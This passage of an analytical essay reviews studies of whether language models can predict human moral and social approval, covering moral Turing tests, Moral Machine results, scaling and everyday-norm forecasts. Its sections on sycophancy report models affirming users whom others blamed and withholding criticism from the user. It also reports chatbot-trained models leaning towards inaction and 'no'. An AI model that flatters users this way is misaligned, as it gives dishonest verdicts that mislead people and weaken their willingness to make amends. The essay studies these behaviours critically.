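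On each quality, a participant's score could run from −10, for choosing GPT-4's passage in all ten pairs, to +10, for choosing the student's every time. The mean was −2.96 for intelligence and −2.10 for agreement, so participants agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than with the student. For compassion the mean was 0.01, which is no preference on average. The median for overall quality was −1.40, a modest lean towards GPT-4, with an effect size of r = −0.64. This r is the test's z-score of −10.88 divided by the square root of 286. It reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4 rather than how well forecasts correlated with ratings.

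The result is still notable because the researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68 and used GPT-4's first attempt each time. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, which may have helped GPT-4. But the test never required GPT-4 to predict anyone's judgment. Both passages about the robbery condemn the robber, so a preference for one of them must come from the reasons or the prose. GPT-4's lead was also larger for moral offences such as robbery than for breaches of convention such as the T-shirt. Predicting that people disapprove of armed robbery takes no skill, so a correct prediction would be least informative in the cases where readers most preferred GPT-4.

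Once participants knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified that passage more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the ordinary one. This failure doesn't count against Drexler's claim either, since a machine can predict approval without sounding like a person.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's moral explanations with those of laypeople, and GPT-4o's advice with an ethicist's. Readers rated the models' responses higher on qualities such as morality and intelligence, according to *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026). But comparing a model with an ethicist is an odd test of forecasting, because ethicists are supposed to say what they think is right even if readers won't like it. An ethicist who got the lower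 rating may have predicted it.

Garcia and colleagues ran their own experiment, which also recorded whether readers agreed with each answer. Thirty people and thirty runs each of two early GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, responded to 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a reason. Another 230 people each read 45 or 46 responses, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the yes or no and with the reason. For 77 of them, the researchers had shortened the model responses and added typing errors to make them look more human. The other 153 saw the responses as written and guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for davinci-002 and 71% for davinci-003.

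The table gives the differences in agreement among those 153 evaluators as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. Personal dilemmas involve harming somebody directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Impersonal dilemmas involve less direct harm, such as diverting the trolley towards a man.

| Scenario | More agreement by actual author | d | More agreement by supposed author | d |
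|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | Human | 0.58 | Human | 0.67 |
| Impersonal dilemma | No clear difference | 0.19 | Human | 0.31 |
| Personal dilemma | Model | 0.49 | Human | 0.50 |

Readers agreed more with responses they thought a person had written, even for the personal dilemmas, where they actually agreed more with the models. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but readers may instead have assumed that a person wrote the responses they liked. Either way, their approval of a response depended on more than whether the model had predicted their view of the dilemma.

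The models' advantage on personal dilemmas came mainly from davinci-003, whose verdicts differed importantly from people's. It endorsed the harmful act less often than people did, and its thirty runs barely differed from one another in how often they endorsed each kind of act. The gap between its endorsement of impersonal and personal acts was 12.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.69 for people.

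A model that always gives the same verdict can match more readers than one whose verdicts vary as people's do. Suppose 70% of people say it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. A model that always gives that verdict matches 70% of readers. A randomly chosen person matches a randomly chosen reader only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), because that person sometimes holds the minority view. The model's success is some evidence that it contains information about the majority, since it has to pick the more popular verdict. But it would give the same verdict whether 55% or 95% of people shared it, and Drexler wanted a model that could distinguish these cases.

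### Verdicts on users' own quarrels

The man with the flatmate is more likely to ask a model whether he was wrong than to ask it what other people would think. Its answer may suffer from sycophancy, the tendency to side with or flatter the person it is talking to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum whose users' votes also labelled the longer stories in ETHICS. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

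The models also affirmed 47% of a separate set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, one of which described pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Most people would surely disapprove of that, and it's hard to believe that the models contain no information about this disapproval. Flattery seems a more likely explanation than ignorance, but the models weren't asked to predict disapproval, so the experiment can't show which is correct.

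The 51% figure is difficult to interpret by itself. The forum had blamed all 2,000 posters, so any disagreement with it counts as leniency, and a program that answered at random would score 50%. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models both sides of a quarrel. GPT-4o rewrote 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, telling each story from the viewpoint of the person who had done wrong. In the sourdough case, the flatmate would have written the original post and the man would narrate the second version. The models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", and on average they cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs.

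If the forum would still blame the man after hearing only his side, at least one of those two answers wrongly predicts its vote. That is a substantial assumption, because the guilty party's story may win over human readers too. The forced choice is also a problem, because a model that treats a quarrel as nobody's fault has to clear both people, and the test counts that as sycophancy. General leniency could produce the whole figure. A model that cleared 69% of narrators, whatever their story, would clear both sides in about 48% of pairs (0.69 squared). The result may also depend on the type of model. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short course project by Wang, reports less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

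Researchers can separate flattery from leniency by keeping the story fixed and changing who seems to be asking. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, did this with seven models and 200 posts from the same forum. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", as if the narrator were a stranger, and then sent it the same post as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the narrator had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

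All seven models criticised users less than they criticised strangers. The table shows three of the models. Its last column is calculated from the published rates of change in both directions.

| Model | Narrator at fault, as a stranger | Share of these criticisms withheld from the user | Narrator at fault, as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 27.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
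| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 43.5% |

Changes in the opposite direction were rare. Claude made none, and GPT-5 blamed the user in only 3.5% of the cases where it had cleared the stranger. General leniency would not explain this difference, because a lenient model would have been lenient in both conditions.

This is the clearest reason to doubt that a model's verdict shows what the same model would forecast. The forum's opinion of a post doesn't depend on whether a model discusses the author as a stranger or as its user. If the model's forecast of that opinion doesn't change either, then when its two verdicts differ, at least one must differ from the forecast. But Li and colleagues compared two verdicts, not a verdict with a forecast, so the model's forecast might change along with its verdict.

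The two conditions also differed in more than the narrator's identity. The researchers took the majority label from five responses when the post was about a stranger, but the model responded to the user only once. The prompts about a stranger also explicitly asked for comment, whereas the user's message consisted of the post alone, so some of the lost criticism may reflect the missing instruction. A further experiment avoids this problem because the post always came from the user and only the information about the user's mood changed. When Gemini was told that the user was, for example, sad or lonely, its sycophancy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. A hundred strangers reading about the sourdough starter wouldn't know the man's mood, so it shouldn't affect a forecast of their votes.

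Even the verdicts on strangers are poor substitutes for forecasts. On the same 200 posts, Claude blamed the narrator in 94% of cases and Qwen, the most lenient of the seven models, in 58%, so they disagreed on at least 36% of the posts. If each post has one majority verdict and the models were forecasting it, one of the two would be wrong on each of those posts, and at least one model would be wrong on 18% or more of all 200. If the models were giving their own verdicts, the same answers may show only that Claude is stricter than Qwen.

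A reply can be gentle in tone but not in its verdict, and some measures of sycophancy don't separate the two. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but its most useful experiment involved comments written by people. It reports that rewriting these comments to sound more receptive, while keeping their conclusions, raised their sycophancy scores. The measures are based on features such as emotional validation and indirect language, so "I can see why the smell bothered you, but you owe her an apology" would probably score higher than "You owe her an apology", although both give the same verdict. Li and colleagues avoided much of this confusion by labelling the verdict separately from the tone.

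### When the popular verdict is the unpopular reply

Winning a person's approval can require contradicting the verdict that most people would give. Cheng, Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed in a quarrel, but didn't know its verdict. Some read a reply that affirmed what they had done, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

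Participants who received the affirming replies felt more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.03 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they thought the affirming replies were better. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average quality rating was 9% higher for these replies in both the first imagined-quarrel experiment and the real-quarrel experiment.

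Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80 people in 100 would blame the man for throwing out the starter, and tells him so. On this evidence, he would probably rate it lower than a model that told him he had done nothing wrong. If developers train on ratings like his, they reward the second model. In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that existing human preference datasets reward sycophantic replies.

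A reward model trained on such data may accurately predict whether someone will like a reply, but Drexler needed predictions of whether people would accept an act. The two predictions can be opposite when the rater is the person who did the act. This is less likely when the rater has no stake in the matter, as in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, but even then the rating depends on both the verdict and the quality of the writing.

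### What to ask the model

A test of Drexler's claim has to ask the model about people's reactions and specify which people and which quantity. For example, it could ask, "If 100 adults in Britain read this account, how many would say that he was in the wrong?" Asking only "Was he wrong?" would not test the claim, because that question doesn't mention people's reactions.

When a model answers with a forum's labels, it can be unclear whether it is giving its own verdict or predicting the forum's vote. In *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT study, models answered some prompts with only the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault". In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o judged that a visitor who had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins was not at fault, although the forum's top comment had blamed the visitor.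 That answer was a poor prediction if it was meant as one, but if it was GPT-4o's own verdict, it doesn't show whether the model could have predicted the forum's reaction.

The most informative experiment would ask the same model for both a verdict on an act and a forecast of whether other people would approve of it. Researchers would ask in separate conversations, once with the man as a stranger and once with him as the user. If only the verdict softened when he was the user, the model would be leaving out criticism that it could still predict from other people. If the forecast softened too, sycophancy would be damaging the ability that Drexler relied on, and a system that consulted the model about its user's plans would get biased predictions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* comes close to this design by comparing "should" and "would" answers, but its "would" question is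 about what people would do, not what they would approve of.

The researchers would also have to report whether they accessed the model through its chat page or through the interface that programmers use, because results from one may not hold for the other. Chat products often add instructions that users don't see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four recent models both ways.

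Studies that collect only verdicts can support Drexler's claim more easily than they can undermine it. If a model's verdicts closely follow people's judgments across many varied and unfamiliar acts, the model must contain most of the information that a forecast would need. If they don't, the model may lack that information, but it may instead be stricter or more lenient than most people, or reluctant to offend the person asking, so only a wrong forecast counts directly against the claim.

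## Moral judgments

The best-known evidence that language models can predict moral judgments is a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios and people's average ratings of the same scenarios, reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). A linear function of the model's ratings therefore accounted for about 90% of the variance in the human averages. The researchers had doubted that a language model could predict people's moral judgments. Later studies also found high correlations, along with errors that lean in one direction, both in ratings of single acts and in choices between two bad options.

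### A correlation of 0.95

The scenarios came from five published papers that reported people's ratings of them. They included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. Dillion and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios from one of the papers as examples. They then compared its ratings of the 464 scenarios with the human averages on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral). Giving examples makes the task more like forecasting people's ratings, because a model that continues the pattern in the examples is imitating the people who produced it.

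Schramowski and colleagues had earlier reached an r of 0.79, but only for labels that separated immoral acts from the rest. Murder and lying get the same label, so a model can do well without distinguishing between them. GPT-3.5 had to place each act on a continuous scale. In one of the five collections, the researchers also checked men, women and different age groups separately, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 for each. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, a model trained specifically on moral judgments.

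Dillion and colleagues called the result one anecdote and made no strong claims about how closely language models match human judgments in general. They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend so much on a few obvious features, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. They expected more errors where intuitions compete, and gave two examples. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

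The wide range of acts also raised the correlation. If the human averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, an r of 0.95 would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 0.62 points, even after the best straight-line correction. Such errors hardly matter when a test mixes rescues with thefts, because their ratings are far apart. But if a test covered only mildly bad acts, and the corrected forecasts for them had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the same errors would lower r to about 0.69. A system choosing between two slightly rude ways of declining an invitation would therefore get much less help from GPT-3.5 than one would expect from an r of 0.95.

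Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) accepted in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that the correlation was impressive, but denied that it would let psychologists do without human participants. They argued that if a model gives a surprising answer about a new scenario, people might share that judgment or the model might be reacting to an odd feature of the wording, and researchers can only find out by asking people. They also pointed out that a model captures average opinion over some past period, whereas opinion can change quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s.

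These objections are weaker against Drexler's argument than against replacing people in experiments. Harding and colleagues agreed that a model's answer can justify a small change in what someone expects people to think. A system checking a plan needs only a better forecast than it would otherwise have, not evidence that meets the standards of a psychology journal, and it can ask people when the forecast is surprising. Developers can also train models on newer text, though the forecasts will still lag behind fast-changing opinion.

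### The size of the errors

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, had written some of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used. He later led a study in *Scientific Reports* of how far the models' ratings were from people's. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Grizzard's team compared their average ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that had produced the 0.95.

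The predictions again correlated highly with the human ratings, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

The count of 52 doesn't show how large the gaps were. If several hundred people rated each situation, the averages would be precise enough to detect even a quarter-point gap. Ohio State University calls the gaps meaningful as well as clear, but doesn't give their average size. Fixed thresholds might work tolerably with errors of a quarter of a point, but not with errors of two points.

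Rescaling would probably remove much of the error, because one straight line can produce all three tendencies that Grizzard's team found. Suppose a model multiplies every human average by 1.2 and adds 0.4. An act that people rate −3 gets −3.2, a neutral act gets 0.4 and one rated +3 gets +4. Subtracting 0.4 and dividing by 1.2 restores all three human ratings. Real errors won't fit a line this neatly, but Dillion and colleagues' correlation gives a rough idea of how much error would remain. If the human averages again had a standard deviation of 2 points, the corrected forecasts would miss by about half a point on average, which is accurate enough to tell a theft from a kindness but not to rank two minor lies.

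Rescaling can't fix the other problem in the university's account, which is that the models often gave different situations the same score. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, whereas the human ratings took 57 different values. Any formula that uses only a model's score will give the same corrected score to two acts that the model scored equally.

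The comparison with 57 is somewhat unfair, because an average over many people can take almost any value even if each person answers in whole numbers. A model that rounded perfect forecasts to the nearest whole number would give few distinct scores and still miss by only about a quarter of a point on average. But the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, which rounding alone would not do. Researchers could get finer scores by averaging the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, as Yu and colleagues did with their questionnaires. This would separate two such situations only if those probabilities differed between them.

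### Inaction and the answer "no"

Dilemmas reveal errors that ratings of single acts can't, because a model has to choose between options that each have a serious drawback. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked language models either to imitate people's decisions in dilemmas or to advise on them. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail. The first experiment compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. The models and people all faced 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

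In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. It is common in people too, so an accurate forecast of their judgments should include some of it, but the models showed too much.

A second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found another bias. Most of the models favoured the answer "no", even when the rewording reversed what "no" meant. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, then contradict itself by answering "no" when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. The third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas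 adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. The models showed both biases again, but the human participants showed neither.

Advice is a verdict, so biased advice doesn't prove that a model would predict people's reactions badly. But imitating people's decisions is much closer to forecasting, and Dolan reports that the biases appeared with different prompting methods. These findings are therefore better evidence against the models' forecasts than most studies of verdicts.

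Predicting what people would do differs from predicting what they would approve of. In the common-good problems, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's, for example by more often endorsing a donation or help for a competitor. These answers mispredict behaviour but may still be right about approval, since people can admire generosity that they don't practise.

In the fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version further trained as a chatbot had strong omission and "no" biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. They concluded that the biases probably arise when developers train models for use as chatbots. Maier told Dolan that the training had rewarded what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

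If this explanation is right, the biases don't count against Drexler's view that written records contain enough evidence of what people approve of. The base model learned from those records without acquiring either bias. Centaur's results also suggest that developers can train a model on human data without introducing these biases. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and other developers train their chatbots differently.

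Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates the effect of the question from the judgment underneath it. Huang's model of the bias is a short formula:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P can be read as the probability that the model picks a particular option, and θ as its underlying leaning towards it. The wording adds or subtracts m, depending on which way round the question is asked. A smaller s pushes P towards 0 or 1, making the model more decisive. Reward models use the same function, σ, to turn a difference in scores into a probability.

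Suppose θ is 0.5, m is 1 and s is 1. The model picks the option 82% of the time with one wording and 38% with the other. A researcher who used only one wording would conclude that the model either clearly favours the option or mildly opposes it. A researcher who used both could convert the percentages back to 1.5 and −0.5 and average them to recover θ, which corresponds to 62%. For this reason, Huang recommends asking each question in its opposing forms. Reversing the words wouldn't remove omission bias, because the same option would still involve doing nothing, so researchers also have to change what happens by default.

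### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million human decisions from 233 countries and territories about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can continue or swerve, and somebody dies either way. The scenarios vary details such as the age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk, and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, wrote the same kind of scenario as text and gave 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4.

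The strength of a preference is the difference between two probabilities, averaged over the other features of the scenarios. If people spare the humans in 80% of choices between humans and pets, and the pets in the other 20%, the preference for humans is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A negative number means that the preference runs the other way. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models and reported these values for the GPT-4 family:

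| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's answers reflected most of the same priorities as people's, but more strongly. As with Grizzard's ratings, rescaling would remove much of the difference. Treating "above 0.9" as 0.9 and fitting a straight line to the six pairs reduces the mean absolute error from about 0.32 to about 0.13. This overstates how well rescaling works, because six points are very few for fitting a line. The line also still leaves the preference for pedestrians too strong and the preference for fit people too weak.

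Takemoto suggested that language models may make more uncompromising decisions than people. This may partly come from comparing one model with a crowd. If 80% of people spare humans over pets and a model does so every time, the model's preference is 1.0 against people's 0.6, even though it agrees with the majority in every case. Takemoto asked the models which outcome was better, so GPT-4's answers don't show whether it could have predicted that a fifth of people would spare the pets. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, the preprint of the experiment with personal and impersonal dilemmas, found that models similarly exaggerated people's reaction to personal harm.

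Some models reversed people's priorities, which exaggeration can't explain. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured passengers over pedestrians, with a value of −0.4 against people's 0.1, and favoured people of lower status, at −0.3 against 0.3. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, at −0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly, at 0.7, both far from the human value of 0.1. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often answered that fewer people would die, which was false. In those cases PaLM 2 seems to have misread the scenario, so those answers aren't good evidence about its priorities.

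Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up. That conclusion seems too broad for the strongest preferences. If humans and pets appear equally often in each case, a model that tends to pick "Case 1" will sometimes spare the pets, which lowers its measured preference for humans. A label bias therefore can't produce a value above 0.9. Weaker preferences and small differences between models are much less reliable.

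### Newer models

Larger models generally make smaller errors on dilemmas, but newer models of the same size show little sign of doing better. For ratings of single acts, Grizzard's comparison stops at GPT-4o, released in 2024, so it doesn't show whether more recent models still exaggerate. The evidence on dilemmas is more recent but doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for omission bias using 218 dilemmas, each in two versions with different defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver says so, while in the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version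 and lets it die in the second. The researchers counted this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as the opposite error, action bias.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
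| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

The number before "B" gives the model's size in billions of parameters. In all three families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. But GPT-4o had less bias than Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6 and Grok 4.3, which are newer. When Grok was inconsistent, it was slightly more likely to act in both versions than to do nothing in both.

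These percentages aren't directly comparable with Cheung and colleagues' results. Their study included GPT-4o, yet that model shows hardly any omission bias here, so the choice of dilemmas and prompts, or the exact version of the model, must matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues also selected dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played different moral philosophers, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. This selection raised the average rate of omission bias among the eight models in the main test to about 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full set.

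The design has two further weaknesses as a test of forecasting. Doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that favours "no" looks the same as one that favours inaction. The study also has no human comparison group. If people would do nothing in both versions of 15% of these dilemmas, Claude, at 17.9%, would be imitating them fairly accurately.

The main test required an immediate "yes" or "no". When the researchers told the eight models to think step by step first, average omission bias fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, but action bias rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. The change was larger in Gemma 3 27B, where omission bias fell from 29.8% to 3.7% and action bias rose from 4.6% to 23.4%. That model became more consistent overall, but most of its remaining errors favored action. A fixed correction for excessive caution would therefore make its answers worse when it reasons first.

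The Moral Machine results also improve slowly with size. Ahmad and Takemoto measured each model's distance from people as the square root of the sum of its squared errors on nine preferences. A model that is off by 0.3 on every preference has a distance of 0.9, which was the median for proprietary models. The closest was a GPT-4 version from January 2024, at 0.6. The later GPT-4o was at 0.9 to 1.0. The distance for Llama's 8B model rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

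In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) repeated the analysis with 75 model configurations, including some models both with and without extended reasoning. The distance was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes about a thousandfold increase. The largest models already had around a trillion parameters, so developers can't expect to remove much of the remaining error by making models bigger. Size explained only half of the variation, and the sizes of the proprietary models were outside estimates. Newer models did no better once Takemoto accounted for size, although 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025, a short period for detecting a trend.

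Models that reasoned at length before answering gave judgments closer to people's, but mainly if the models were small. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning reduces the distance from human judgments by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, 20% for ten billion, 9% for a hundred billion, and not at all for a trillion. Some of the remaining distance may arise because all three Moral Machine studies asked models for their own verdicts rather than for predictions of people's verdicts.

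## Everyday social norms

Much of what people approve or disapprove of in a day is too minor to be a moral question. A judgment of social appropriateness is about whether a behaviour suits the situation. Eating a sandwich is inappropriate during a job interview but unremarkable in a park, and hardly anyone would call it wrong in the way that theft is wrong. Social and moral judgments overlap, because many breaches of manners also hurt someone. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), Americans rated 450 everyday breaches of norms and judged 78% of them socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong.

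Appropriateness is a demanding test for Drexler's argument because the argument relies on written records, and the rules of appropriateness are mostly unwritten. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) define everyday norms this way in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Legal codes and court rulings contain little about whether one may sing on a bus, so a model has to learn such rules from passing remarks and from scenes in which somebody breaks them.

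### Forecasts of 555 average ratings

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested whether language models had learned these norms. They combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as in church, on a date and in an elevator, to make 555 scenarios. 555 US participants, roughly balanced by gender, age, education and political ideology, had rated the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario had about 40 ratings.

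The researchers told each model to imagine people from the United States giving these ratings and to estimate the average to two decimal places. They did this five times for each scenario and averaged the answers. This prompt calls for a forecast, unlike most of the prompts in the studies of moral judgment.

GPT-4.5's forecasts accounted for 89% of the variance in the human averages, GPT-5's for 91% and Claude Sonnet 4's for 82%. GPT-5's figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, the same as GPT-3.5's correlation with moral ratings. The researchers also counted the participants whose ratings were further from the averages than each model's forecasts were. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers repeated the count after rounding the models' forecasts.

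| Model | MAE, continuous | MAE, whole numbers | Participants outperformed, continuous | Participants outperformed, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

With 40 raters per scenario, even perfect forecasts of the national averages would have had an MAE of around 0.25.

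GPT-5's predictions correlated more strongly with the ratings than GPT-4.5's but had a larger mean absolute error. Strimling and colleagues concluded that predicting how scenarios compare and predicting where they fall on the scale are separate abilities. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5's predictions were too extreme, which would raise the error without lowering the correlation. Claude's predictions clustered at a few values, such as 1.25, 2.35 and 7.85, much like the models' moral ratings in Grizzard's study.

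### Why a model can beat nearly everyone

The percentages of participants that the models outperformed sound more impressive than they are, because the models forecast an average while each participant reported a personal view. A participant who thinks it perfectly fine to take a selfie in church will answer 9, even if she knows that most people would answer 2. Her answer counts as a seven-point error, although she could have forecast the average exactly.

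The size of this effect follows from the study's own figures. The median standard error of the human averages was 0.32 points, which, multiplied by the square root of 40, gives a standard deviation of about 2 points for individual ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical participant would be 0.8 standard deviations, or about 1.6 points, from the average, about twice as far as GPT-5. Because each participant rated dozens of scenarios, few could have stayed close to the average throughout by luck.

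A model also has an advantage over any single participant because it learns from many people's remarks, which should make it good at predicting what people think on average. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) treats language models as aggregators of opinion, assuming that the more often people endorse a statement in the training text, the more likely a model is to accept it. This helps explain the models' accuracy, but it also means that the test suits what language models do best.

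Strimling and colleagues defended the comparison by arguing that when people rate appropriateness, they report what they believe the shared norm to be more than their personal preference. If so, each participant was estimating the same quantity as the model. The argument is partly right. Someone asked whether it is appropriate to whistle in an elevator probably thinks about how other passengers would take it, which they would not do if asked whether they enjoy whistling. But people can know that their own standards are unusual, and the instructions did not ask them to set those standards aside.

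The researchers acknowledged the problem and proposed a fairer test, which they have since run, in which people would also forecast the average. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) compares six models with 320 people who estimated the average ratings of the same 555 scenarios. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person, though this is a weaker result than beating 98% of participants. Many people gave extreme answers even when estimating what a whole population would say, as if everyone found a behaviour either fine or unacceptable. The difference in instructions therefore can't explain all of the models' lead.

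### Errors that the models share

The models' largest errors are more worrying for Drexler than their average error, because several models often made the same large errors. The table shows how far each model's forecast was from the human average in four scenarios. A minus sign means the model underestimated how appropriate people found the behaviour. The last column shows the error that would remain after averaging the four forecasts.

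| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All four averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 | −1.92 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 | −2.63 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 | +2.38 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 | −0.69 |

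Strimling and colleagues offered explanations for the first three errors. People probably took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns, prayers or scripture along with everyone else, while three of the models treated it as a private activity that might disturb the service. People usually disapprove of mumbling, but in a cinema it may be the politest way to speak to a companion. Films and novels often show couples kissing in cinemas, although other people in the audience may not like it. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the errors and did not test them.

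The disagreement over the church example may be due more to the description than to the model. The three-word description doesn't specify what the person is reading, and people and models made different assumptions. Adding "from a hymn book" might remove most of the disagreement, and asking both people and models about the longer version would have tested this. Kissing at the movies is less ambiguous, so the models seem to be wrong about the norm itself in that case.

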